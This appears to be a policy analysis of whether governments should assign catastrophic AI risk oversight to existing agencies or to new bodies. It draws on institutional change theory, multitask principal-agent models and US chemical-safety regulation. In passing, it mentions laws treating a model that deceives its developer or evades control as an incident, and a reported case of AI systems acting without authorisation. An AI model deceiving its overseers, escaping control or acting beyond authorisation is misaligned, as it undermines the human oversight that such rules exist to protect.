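# Adding Catastrophic AI Risk to the Work of Existing Institutions: When It Strengthens Oversight and When It Weakens It

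## The question and the theory of gradual institutional change

Governments that want to guard against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can create new bodies or add the task to existing agencies and laws. Adding it looks cheaper and faster, since an existing agency already has offices, lawyers and legal powers. But officials may lack the skills for the new task, rank it below their old ones, or interpret it in terms of the work they have always done. The practical question is when adding the task works and when it results in weak oversight.

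A recent example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's database of AI legislation includes the text of the law as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Cal OES, best known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, receives these reports through a portal in its cybersecurity centre, as its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page shows. An emergency office knows how to take in warnings and pass them on, but it needs rather different skills to judge a report that a model has deceived its own developer, which can count as an incident under the law.

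Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify these models by the amount of computation used in training and by the size of the developer. The California law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm, and each law sets its own threshold. California's is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

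Narrow-AI rules govern particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. The agency that already polices hiring or credit can often enforce them as part of its ordinary work. A host agency, meaning an existing body to which a government adds a new task, usually stays within its own field when it enforces narrow-AI rules but often has to work outside it to enforce frontier AI rules.

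### Four modes of change

Much of the vocabulary for describing such additions comes from *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), by the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen. They argued that earlier theories explained why institutions last but gave a poor account of how they change, because they attributed change to outside shocks. Much change is gradual. The British House of Lords, for example, was a chamber of hereditary aristocrats in the early nineteenth century. Governments cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary peers around 2000. By then, without being abolished, the chamber had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

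The theory's first premise is that institutions distribute money and power, so some people always have a reason to change them, and those who benefit have to keep defending them. The second is that rules leave room for discretion, because drafters cannot foresee every case, rely on assumptions they never write down, and usually leave enforcement to others. Mahoney and Thelen take an example from Robert Lieberman's work on the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress created the commission in 1964 with very weak powers, more or less by design, as part of a compromise over the Civil Rights Act. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges read the law broadly, and the weak provision became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

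The theory sorts gradual change into four modes, according to what becomes of the old rules and whether new ones arrive.

| Mode | What becomes of the old rules | Their effect in practice | Do new rules arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Taken off the books | Ends with them | Yes |
| Layering | Kept and maintained | Stays the same | Yes |
| Drift | Kept but neglected | Changes | No |
| Conversion | Kept and put to new uses | Changes | No |

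Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when market institutions in China and Cuba competed with state-run ones and drew people away from them. Layering adds new rules or bodies to existing ones, which stay in force. For example, a government that introduces school vouchers leaves the existing school system standing, but over time the vouchers are likely to undermine neighbourhood schools and their local financing. Drift happens when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules, so the same rules have different effects. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for instance, held on to power partly by declining to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities. Conversion happens when people reinterpret unchanged rules to serve new purposes, as when new leaders gradually turned the YMCA from a mainly religious mission into a broad community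 organisation.

In the table, layering leaves the effect of the old rules unchanged, but in their text Mahoney and Thelen define it as an addition that changes how the original rules shape behaviour, as the vouchers do. The most sensible reading is probably that layering does not touch the old rules directly, and that any change in their effect comes later, through the addition.

Layering includes both giving new duties to old agencies and
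founding an AI agency alongside existing regulators, since in both cases the old rules and bodies all stay in force. The choice between a host agency and a new body is therefore mostly a choice between two kinds of layering. Displacement would mean closing the old regulators, which few people propose.

### Vetoes and discretion

Mahoney and Thelen predict the mode of change from the political setting and the rules themselves. In the political setting, they ask whether defenders of the existing rules can block change, either because they are powerful or because the process has many veto points, where opponents can stop a proposal. In the rules, they look at how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing them. Each combination favours one mode of change and suits a particular kind of actor, shown in parentheses in the table.

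| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Layering (subversives) | Drift (parasitic symbionts) |
| Weak vetoes | Displacement (insurrectionaries) | Conversion (opportunists) |

Strong vetoes make displacement unlikely because defenders of the old rules can block their repeal. Defenders can often resist an open reinterpretation just as effectively, so conversion is harder too. That leaves layering and drift, neither of which requires anyone to change the old rules.

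Where the rules also leave officials little discretion, enforcement follows the rules closely and drift becomes difficult. Reformers then have to add to the existing arrangements, as happened with public pensions in Europe. Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling the public schemes but could not prevent the addition of voluntary supplementary pensions, which conservatives hope will shift the system towards private provision in the long run.

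Where officials have wide discretion, opponents of a rule have the easier option of letting it decay, because the power to veto proposals cannot force officials to enforce a law vigorously or a legislature to update it. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, has produced very different results under different presidents with the same law, depending on how hard it enforced that law.

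A single AI measure could plausibly go through both outcomes that the theory associates with strong vetoes. In a legislature with many veto points, a new duty for an existing agency may be the most that advocates of AI safety can get. Once in force, the duty is itself an institution, with its own opponents and room for discretion. If officials can decide how closely to look and opponents can block later amendments, the theory suggests drift. The California law partly guards against this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, though the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

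### Who brings the change about

The actors in the theory differ in whether they want to preserve an institution and whether they follow its rules. Insurrectionaries do neither, and they mobilise openly for rapid displacement.

Symbionts depend on an institution that others built and want it to survive, but they break its rules. Parasitic symbionts exploit the institution for private gain. In Kenya, fraudsters sold forged land documents to people who trusted such papers, which eroded the trust that their scheme relied on. Politicians let this happen, and the land title system drifted. Mutualistic symbionts break the letter of a rule to serve its spirit, and they tend to make the institution stronger.

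Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever it offers. In 1981 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to promote company-level forms of representation that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

Mahoney and Thelen associate layering with subversives, who want to displace an institution but follow its rules until they can oppose it openly. In the meantime, they promote new rules at its edges and draw support away from the centre. They avoid open alliances with both the institution's defenders and its challengers, since either would expose them. Mahoney and Thelen's example, from a study by Tulia Falleti, is Brazilian health care. Under authoritarian rule, advocates of a municipal system worked their way into the existing institutions and built an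 alternative at local level. When democracy came, the foundations of a universal and decentralised system were already there.

This part of the theory fits AI oversight less well. A legislator who gives an emergency office a new duty shows no sign of wanting to abolish the office. Someone might support a limited reporting law as a quiet first step towards licensing. But a company might just as easily welcome such a law because it reduces pressure for stricter rules, in which case the new layer would help keep things as they are.

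### What the critics leave standing

*Reconceptualizing layering* (Capano, 2019) allows for that possibility. Capano argues that writers had come to use "layering" as a synonym for any incremental change, without specifying the change or its effects. Capano would treat it as a mode of institutional design, in which policymakers deliberately add an element and may seek stability as well as change. The analyst's job is then to establish what they added and what effects it had.

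*Institutional Layering* (van der Heijden, 2011) traced the concept of layering through 60 years of use and found that its meaning had changed incrementally, though it was still useful as a bridge between theories of gradual change and theories of long stability with sudden breaks. *Studying Incremental Institutional Change* (van der Heijden and Kuhlmann, 2017) reviewed the peer-reviewed empirical studies that had applied Thelen's ideas between 2005 and 2015. Critics had long complained that the theory's concepts were unclear, its model of agency too static and its analytical power low. The review found considerable quantitative support for these complaints. It also found that scholars who tried to repair the theory tended to stretch its concepts or coin new ones, which weakened it further.

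In *When do institutions “bite”?*, Giovanni Capoccia raises a more basic objection, that institutions explain little if people can always reshape their rules. Capoccia accepts that gradual change is common and that loose enforcement and shifting coalitions drive much of it, but argues that the theory does not explain when institutions resist change. Capoccia proposes two conditions under which they do.

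When many connected laws consistently use the same categories, judges and officials have their reputations to consider when they interpret the rules, and reformers who reject the categories start at a disadvantage. In West Germany after 1949, the constitution, the statutes on parties and public employment, and the constitutional court's rulings all made a similar distinction between legitimate and illegitimate political activity. That distinction lasted through decades of controversy, including a bitter dispute in the 1970s over the political vetting of civil servants.

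The other condition is control over timing. If a scandal forces the people in charge of an institution to put reform on the agenda, but they decide when to act, they can wait for public attention to fade and then pass something cosmetic or nothing at all. Capoccia draws here on Pepper Culpepper's research into company law. During the 2000s, French politicians repeatedly answered scandals over executive pay with calls for tighter rules, but the government kept leaving the matter to industry committees and self-regulation. Companies escaped any substantial and binding limit. Politicians deferred to managers because the rules were technical and voters seldom cared about them for long.

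Both conditions seem likely to matter for AI. Officials at an agency whose statutes all use settled categories, such as products or workplaces, may force a general-purpose model into a category that does not fit. The rules for frontier AI are also technical, and the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, so delay after an incident could have the same effect as a veto.

Capoccia adds that discretion is hard to measure unless a rule sets a number, as a minimum wage does. These difficulties make the theory safer to use as a set of definitions and questions than as a way to make predictions. The four modes still distinguish kinds of change that the word "reform" lumps together, as long as one applies them strictly and does not infer anyone's motives from the mode. Vetoes and discretion are still worth looking for, even if nobody can measure them exactly. The typology of actors is the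 least useful part, at least for the cases relevant here.

### Five measures

The theory concerns which mode of change occurs, and even a perfect prediction of the mode would not show whether the result is good. In the cases of the American employment commission and the French Auroux laws, people reinterpreted an ambiguous law, but its intended beneficiaries gained in the American case and lost in the French one. The absence of disaster is also a poor test, because catastrophes are rare and many years can pass without one even when oversight is weak. It makes more sense to examine the arrangement itself, and five measures cover most of what can go right or wrong.

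*Authority* is the host's power to compel. An agency that may only receive reports has little authority compared with one that may demand documents, inspect premises, impose fines or halt a release. The authority must also cover the right firms. A regulator with full control over the firms that use AI may have none over the firm that trained the model.

*Capacity* is money and skilled staff. Mahoney and Thelen note that weak administration gives opponents of a rule an opportunity for drift and conversion. For AI, the scarce resource is expertise, and every way of getting it has drawbacks. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, compares several options. Permanent staff build the government's own knowledge, but they are expensive and can lose touch with a fast-moving industry. Fellows on loan from companies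 and universities bring current knowledge, but also conflicts of interest and a short institutional memory.

*Priority* covers how the new task ranks among the host's duties and whether it conflicts with them. An agency with several goals has to choose how to divide its effort, and it does not always favor the newest goal.

*Fit* is how well a rule's scope and triggers match the hazard. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, in which AI systems acted without authorisation. The statute's wording shows how such gaps arise. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that harm has already happened, and two of those require death or bodily injury, so a near miss can easily fall outside the law.

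*Durability* concerns who can undo the arrangement, and how easily. A minister can reverse a ministerial decision, but a statute lasts until the legislature repeals it or a sunset clause ends it on a set date. Durability can also be a drawback, because the vetoes that make a law hard to repeal also make it hard to fix, so a badly fitting law may last for a long time.

These measures should not be added into a single score, because strength on one does not make up for a lack of another. An office needs both the legal power to act and enough staff time to use it.

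### The general case for each course

Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, two researchers at Georgetown University, make the fullest case for existing agencies in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2024. First, they argue that agencies can start sooner because they can use the powers they have, whereas a new regulator would have to wait for a divided Congress. Second, agencies know their industries, and the two researchers think it is easier to teach a range of specialists how AI works than to teach AI experts the details of every industry. Third, they argue that existing legal powers can cover AI. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and appliances, whether or not an aircraft carries AI. They expect most regulators to find similar powers if they look.

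Corrigan and Daniels concede that agencies will have to overhaul their testing procedures and hire technical staff, that some uses of AI lie outside every agency's remit, and that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, has made the reach of existing powers less certain. The larger difficulty is their premise that AI systems are tools, most of whose uses already fall under some regulator. That is largely right for narrow AI, and their argument is strong there. But the catastrophic risk from frontier AI lies in the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Aviation and banking regulators have no obvious authority over a model that can help design a pathogen, or one that escapes its developer's control.

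The argument for a new body is strongest here. The Special Competitive Studies Project set out the options for a US authority on high-consequence AI uses. A standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place, have a view across other regulators' overlapping jurisdictions, and keep the task from being neglected in a department with many older obligations. It would also cost the most to set up, take the longest, and risk duplicating the work of sector regulators or reducing them to rubber stamps. An office inside an existing agency would avoid much of the cost and delay and could use the host's powers. But the host might reshape the new mission to fit its old mandates, and other agencies might stop regarding the office as neutral. A unit in the White House would be more neutral but would have no power to regulate.

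The two camps disagree about whether it is quicker to use existing institutions or build new ones. In *Foundations for the Future*, a study of institution building for AI, Stix (2021) suggests that building something fit for purpose may be quicker, cheaper and more effective than spending time and political goodwill on restructuring what exists. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Corrigan and Daniels are considering an agency that uses its powers more or less as they stand, while Stix is considering one that would need rebuilding first. Which option is quicker therefore depends on how much the existing institution would have to change to do the job, and for frontier AI it would often have to change a lot.

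A crisis may leave no time to build new institutions. According to the London think tank Chatham House, crises more often activate existing mechanisms than produce new ones. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbon gases. A full draft had existed for years before governments were ready to agree to it. Chatham House therefore recommends that governments prepare agreements and emergency powers before a crisis, and widen the mandates of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to include a formal role in crisis response. The institutes already have the technical staff and working agreements with the leading AI companies. They would still need secure funding and political legitimacy, and ministers would have to settle the institutes' relations with rival authorities.

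Together with Capoccia's point about timing, this suggests that the opportunity after an incident is short and that governments will mostly respond with the institutions they already have. Stix also observes that governments fall back on existing institutions when events surprise them, and worries about the consequence. Institutions are hard to change, so an early choice of host institution, or an early decision not to create a new body, can constrain AI policy long after the reasons for it no longer apply.

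## Why an agency may neglect a duty added to its old ones

An agency can have the legal powers and money for a new duty and still give it little attention. Economists analyse this with principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) and cannot fully observe what the agent does. Here the legislature is the principal and the agency is the agent.

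### Effort follows measurement

Early versions of the theory gave the agent a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several. A reward for one task still makes the agent work harder, but it also draws the agent's attention away from the others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests cover and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

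In the model, the principal pays a rate α for each unit of measured performance. If the principal can measure the first of two tasks but not the second, the best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the error in measuring the first task. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for the agent's time, and the best reward for the measurable task then falls as the other task becomes more valuable. It can fall to zero even if the principal can measure the first task perfectly. C₁₂ is negative when work on one task makes the other easier, and the principal should then reward the measurable task more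 strongly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who can switch effort freely between the tasks. Any reward for the measurable task then leads the agent to put all their effort into it. If the other task is essential, the principal does best to pay a flat wage, because the agent then has no reason to resist instructions about how to divide the work.

The problem arises in government even though most civil servants already earn something close to a flat wage, because politicians reward and punish whole agencies through budgets, hearings and changes to their jurisdiction. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applied the theory to US federal agencies and concluded that they will do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen without lazy officials or an industry that has captured its regulator. Even officials who want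 exactly what Congress wants will face the distortion, because Congress cannot be sure of their motives and judges them by what it can measure.

Preventing a rare catastrophe is one of the hardest duties to measure, because years without one are poor evidence of good oversight. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year under good oversight and 2 per cent under poor oversight, the chance of a decade without one would be about 90 per cent and 82 per cent respectively. An agency can count inspections or incident reports instead, but those figures mostly show how busy it has been.

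### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 100 units of effort to divide between a visible duty (e₁) and the prevention of a rare catastrophe (e₂). Its reward, in budget and public approval, is 3√e₁ + √e₂. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a duty achieves less than the one before. The 3 means that politicians and the public reward results on the visible duty three times as strongly as results on prevention.

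The agency does best when it cannot gain by moving effort from one duty to the other. A little more effort adds 3/(2√e₁) per unit to the reward if it goes to the visible duty and 1/(2√e₂) if it goes to prevention. Setting these equal gives √e₁ = 3√e₂, so e₁ = 9e₂. Since the two must add up to 100, the agency puts 90 units into the visible duty and 10 into prevention.

Suppose that society values the duties equally, so that the worth of the agency's work is √e₁ + √e₂. The agency's choice yields √90 + √10, or 12.65. An even split yields √50 + √50, or 14.14, the most 100 units can achieve. The legislature might instead ring-fence 30 units for prevention, so that the agency may not spend them on anything else. The agency would put the other 70 into the visible duty, which yields √70 + √30, or 13.84.

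| | Visible duty | Prevention | Agency's reward | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own choice | 90 | 10 | 31.62 | 12.65 |
| 30 units ring-fenced | 70 | 30 | 30.58 | 13.84 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 28.28 | 14.14 |

Ring-fencing recovers about 80 per cent of the lost value and reduces the agency's reward by only about 3 per cent. The agency would still gain by undoing the ring-fence, for instance by quietly giving routine work to the prevention staff, so someone has to check how those staff spend their time.

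The example's square roots make the first few units of effort on a duty the most productive, which favours ring-fencing. But a duty that needs a laboratory or a full team of specialists might achieve nothing with 10 units, and perhaps nothing with 30. The example also omits officials' professional pride and the way a disaster elsewhere can change what politicians reward. Most importantly, it assumes that work on one duty never helps with the other, although an agency's duties often share skills, staff and information.

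### Evidence from American agencies

Biber gives several reasons why agencies often fail to find a better way to measure a neglected duty, which could in principle solve the problem. Agencies usually pay less than private firms, so they attract staff by offering a mission, and people who joined for one mission may have little interest in measuring progress on another. Managers also tend to narrow a vague goal to something they can track and to hire professionals trained in it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, for example, long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, which were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug distribution and brought less risk of corruption and scandal.

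Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which Congress created around the start of the twentieth century to protect watersheds and produce timber. Laws in 1960 and 1976 added other goals, including wildlife and recreation, yet the service kept increasing timber production through the 1980s. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl and other species of old forests, the service was slow to collect information about those species. Its priorities changed substantially only in the late 1980s and 1990s, as lawsuits over the owl put pressure on it and it hired people from a wider range of professions.

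Biber acknowledges that congressional budget committees and President Reagan were pressing the service for more timber, so some of the neglect was obedience to them. Biber still attributes part of the delay to the service's own culture, and the evidence about its foresters' training and attitudes supports that. The case also shows that a statute can give an agency a duty that the politicians who control its budget do not much want it to perform.

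Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, studied a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less certain about their agency's priorities, which helps explain the poor results. The Social Security Administration, one of Carrigan's examples, had been working well until it began evaluating disability claims in the late 1970s. Its staff then came into conflict with clients who had once supported them.

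In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) had earlier challenged a simpler explanation of such failures, which blames agencies' mixed missions. After the Gulf oil spill of 2010, commentators applied this explanation to the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, and they made similar criticisms of financial and nuclear regulators. Carrigan used ratings from a White House exercise that covered nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, according to a review published by the Cato Institute. Carrigan matched the programmes to 144 agencies and compared regulators that had other work with ordinary regulators and with agencies that did not regulate. Those that combined regulation with other work were less successful in meeting their goals, but they did about equally badly at both kinds of work. If regulation had simply lost out to the other work, one would expect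 the other work to have gone well.

This suggests that neglect is only part of the problem and that confusion about priorities can damage everything an agency does. The evidence has limits, since governments may give extra programmes to agencies whose work is already difficult, and a rating of ordinary performance only indirectly measures how well an agency prevents disasters. Still, Carrigan's distinction is useful for AI. An office that has to both promote and police the AI industry would have conflicting duties. An emergency office that only receives incident reports would avoid that conflict, though its staff would still have to divide their time between the reports and emergencies such as fires and floods.

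Older duties can suffer instead of the new one, because the advantage goes to whichever duty politicians reward. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress moved the Coast Guard, which had environmental and safety functions, into the new Department of Homeland Security. According to Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, new missions, budget changes and the reorganisation itself then constrained the Coast Guard's regulatory work. A bipartisan group of legislators had foreseen this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

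Politicians may intend such effects. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that politicians fight over the structure of agencies because it shapes how those agencies interpret the law. They suggest that earlier presidents used reorganisations to gain control over functions that had little to do with the stated purpose, as with Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Energy Department. Similarly, if an incident made frontier AI a political priority, the host agency could move staff and money to it from older duties, and a government might welcome this.

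### Remedies and what they cost

Two common remedies are to rank one goal above the others and to separate the conflicting missions inside the agency. Carrigan warns that even when these settle the conflict, staff may neglect the lower-ranked goals or fail to coordinate the separated ones. Biber considers a wider range of remedies and finds a drawback in each.

A legislature can split the agency. Theory gives this some support, since Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and those that are hardest to measure in another. Congress did something similar in 2002 when it divided the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had both served immigrants and enforced the law against them, into three bodies. But a split works badly when the duties depend on each other. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation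 on the same land would need constant coordination, and a new body to coordinate them would have to balance the same conflicting goals. The legislature can avoid this by making the hardest decisions itself, as Congress did in 1964 when it reserved the power to designate wilderness areas. But this takes up the time that delegation was meant to save, and Congress has since had to pass dozens of wilderness statutes.

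It can also try to change the agency from within. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. Biber thinks the law's most important effect may have come through hiring, because agencies needed biologists and other specialists to write the studies, and these people brought different priorities. In some agencies, however, the specialists worked in isolated units with little influence, or managers gave the studies to outside consultants. The law worked better where courts, Congress or the public kept pressure on the agency. If an existing agency takes on AI oversight, a few technical recruits will probably achieve little unless they have a say in its main decisions.

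Lawmakers can also require the agency to consult a body that cares about the neglected goal. The federal commission that licenses hydroelectric dams had long favoured quick approval over environmental protection. In 1986 Congress required it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, whose research Biber uses, found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that this change was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. Consultation is fairly cheap, but the deciding agency can ignore the advice, and the advisers may stop giving it if their criticism makes enemies and changes little.

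The outside monitor can instead have binding power. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to ensure that their actions do not threaten the survival of a protected species, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. Such lawsuits helped force a drastic cut in logging in the north-western forests where the spotted owl lived. Biber considers this probably the most effective remedy, but it can bring heavy litigation and delay. When the Port of Oakland wanted to expand, it needed approval from several agencies, each with a narrow goal and a veto. After several years of reviews and lawsuits, the agencies had still not settled whether or how the port could dredge San Francisco Bay. A binding monitor for frontier AI would bring similar litigation and delay, and it would also need a standard of acceptable risk clear enough for a court to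 apply.

### When two duties are cheaper together

All of these remedies assume that the duties compete, but some duties help each other. When the wildlife agencies studied the effects of dams on fish, for example, they gathered information they could use in their other work. An inspector who already visits a site can check for a second hazard on the same trip, and an agency that can already demand documents does not need a new statute to demand them for a related purpose. In Carrigan's formal model (*Clarity or collaboration*, 2017), competing missions make priorities less clear and harm performance, but a single agency can still do better than two if the underlying tasks need coordination.

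Suppose we change the worked example so that every four units of effort on the visible duty also do the work of one unit on prevention. The agency would now put all 100 units into the visible duty and none directly into prevention. Society would still receive √100 + √25, or 15, compared with 14.14 from two separate bodies with 50 units each and no overlap in their work. The combined agency does better than the separate bodies whenever more than about 17 per cent of its work on the visible duty carries over to prevention.

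Nobody can measure that share precisely, but it probably varies greatly with the host institution and the hazard. A cybersecurity office could use many of its existing staff and contacts to investigate a model that attacks computer networks. Those staff and contacts would be much less help in judging whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen.

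## Chemical accidents: new rules inside two agencies and a separate investigation board

In 1990 the US Congress gave two agencies the job of preventing chemical catastrophes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already inspected factories for hazards to workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already regulated air pollution from factories. An explosion or a toxic cloud can harm workers and pollute the air, so the new duties seemed likely to overlap a good deal with the old ones.

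Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 after a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas in December 1984 and killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. American plants then had serious accidents too, including a 1989 explosion that killed 23 workers at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. The amendments were a case of layering, in which Congress told OSHA to write a standard for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, told EPA to write rules on accidental releases, and created an independent Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents.

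### What the two rules make a plant do

OSHA issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. It sets rules for how a plant's hazards are managed but leaves most engineering choices to the owner. The owner first collects information on the plant's chemicals and equipment. A team then examines each process for what could go wrong and how bad the result would be, and repeats this hazard analysis at least every five years. The owner must also write operating procedures, train workers, maintain critical equipment, review changes to a process before making them, investigate accidents and near misses, and audit compliance every three years.

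EPA's Risk Management Program took its main form in 1996. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA's latest proposal to amend the programme, describes three levels. Program 1 has minimal requirements and applies where a worst-case release would reach no homes, schools or hospitals and the process has had no accident with off-site effects in the past five years. Program 3 covers the more dangerous processes, including all those under OSHA's standard, and its prevention duties are almost identical to OSHA's. Program 2 has lighter duties and covers the simpler processes in between. A plant must also model its worst-case release, coordinate with local emergency services and file a plan with EPA.

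| | OSHA's standard | EPA's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Workers on the site | People and environment around it |
| Trigger | Listed toxic or reactive chemicals above a threshold, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid | Listed toxic or flammable chemicals above a threshold |
| Worst-case analysis | No | Yes |
| Plan filed with the agency | No | Yes |
| Publicly owned waterworks | Outside federal OSHA's reach | Covered |
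| Examples of exemptions | Retail facilities, oil and gas drilling | Ammonia that farmers hold as fertiliser |

Most of EPA's thresholds are 10,000 pounds or more, though some are as low as 500, according to AgencyIQ's *EPA poised to strengthen chemical facility risk management program regulations*. The filing requirement gives EPA a register of the plants it covers, which OSHA lacks. The 1990 law also places a general duty on owners to prevent releases of unlisted extremely hazardous substances, without requiring them to file a plan.

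The Chemical Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes to companies, trade bodies and regulators, including OSHA and EPA, but it cannot issue fines or orders. For example, after an explosion killed two workers at US Steel's Clairton Coke Works in August 2025, OSHA issued 10 citations and fined the company $118,214 (Raby, 2026, *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast*), while the Board recommended written procedures for flushing gas valves.

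### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that processed petrol components. For about three hours they pumped liquid into a distillation tower without draining any. The level gauge gave a false reading and an alarm failed. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid poured through relief valves into an old drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire and exploded. Fifteen people died, all in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and about 180 were injured.

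In its final report, published in 2007, the Board blamed BP for cutting budgets at an ageing refinery and for judging safety by its rate of personal injuries. That rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts. It can improve while the risk of an explosion grows, and managers at Texas City had taken false comfort from it.

OSHA had made much the same mistake. It used injury rates to choose many of the workplaces it inspected, and refineries tend to have low injury rates. Its inspectors had visited Texas City several times in the preceding years, mostly after deaths, but had never done a planned, comprehensive process safety inspection there. The Board found that OSHA had done only nine such inspections nationwide in its targeted industries between 1995 and March 2005, none of them at a refinery. Few OSHA inspectors were trained to do them.

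After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 violations at the refinery and imposed a fine of about $21 million. Its authority to look for such violations dated from 1992. A shortage of money partly explains why it did not find them earlier, since a full refinery inspection can take a specialist team months. But OSHA was making tens of thousands of inspections a year, so its choices about how to spend its money also mattered. Biber's account would predict those choices, because an agency that measures its work by the number of inspections has little reason to spend months on one.

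OSHA began a special programme of refinery inspections in 2007. In 2015 it changed how it tallied its work, so that a process safety inspection counted for as much as several ordinary ones. Both changes address the incentive directly, but the first came only after 15 deaths, and the second came a decade after those deaths.

### West, Texas, 2013

The failure at the West Fertilizer Company, in the town of West, Texas, was mainly a failure of regulatory coverage. On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out in a building where the company stored ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode when heated and contaminated. About 30 tons of it detonated while firefighters were at the scene. The blast killed 15 people, including 12 emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also damaged a nursing home, an apartment building and several schools.

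The company also sold anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas stored under pressure. Both agencies listed this gas, so the company had filed a plan with EPA that dealt with an ammonia leak. The plan did not have to consider ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded, because neither agency listed it.

OSHA's standard did not apply even to the ammonia, because it exempted retail facilities. OSHA had long interpreted "retail" to include any business that earned more than half its income from sales to end users, so a bulk supplier of farm chemicals counted as retail. An older OSHA standard on explosives contained rules for storing ammonium nitrate, but OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985.

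These gaps have proved hard to close. The Board recommended that both agencies bring fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate under their accident prevention rules, but EPA's revisions of 2017 and 2024 did not add it. In 2015 OSHA tried to narrow the retail exemption with a memorandum that reinterpreted the word "retail". Trade groups sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court threw the memorandum out because OSHA had skipped the public consultation that a new standard requires. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, OSHA attempted conversion, and the firms that benefited from the old reading used the courts as a veto point.

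Having two agencies gave little protection here. A second regulator is most useful if it is likely to notice what the first one misses, but OSHA and EPA had both left out the same substance.

### A rule that changes with the president

According to EPA's history of the rule, the explosion at West helped prompt President Obama's August 2013 order to improve chemical safety. EPA published the resulting amendments on 13 January 2017, a week before Obama left office. Their most contested requirement was a safer technology and alternatives analysis. Plants in the paper, petroleum and chemical industries would have to consider using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it or simplifying the process, as well as other protections such as blast walls and alarms. The amendments also required outside audits and deeper investigations after accidents.

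The Trump administration delayed the amendments until February 2019. A court struck down the delay in 2018, but EPA rescinded most of the new prevention requirements in December 2019. Most of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to EPA.

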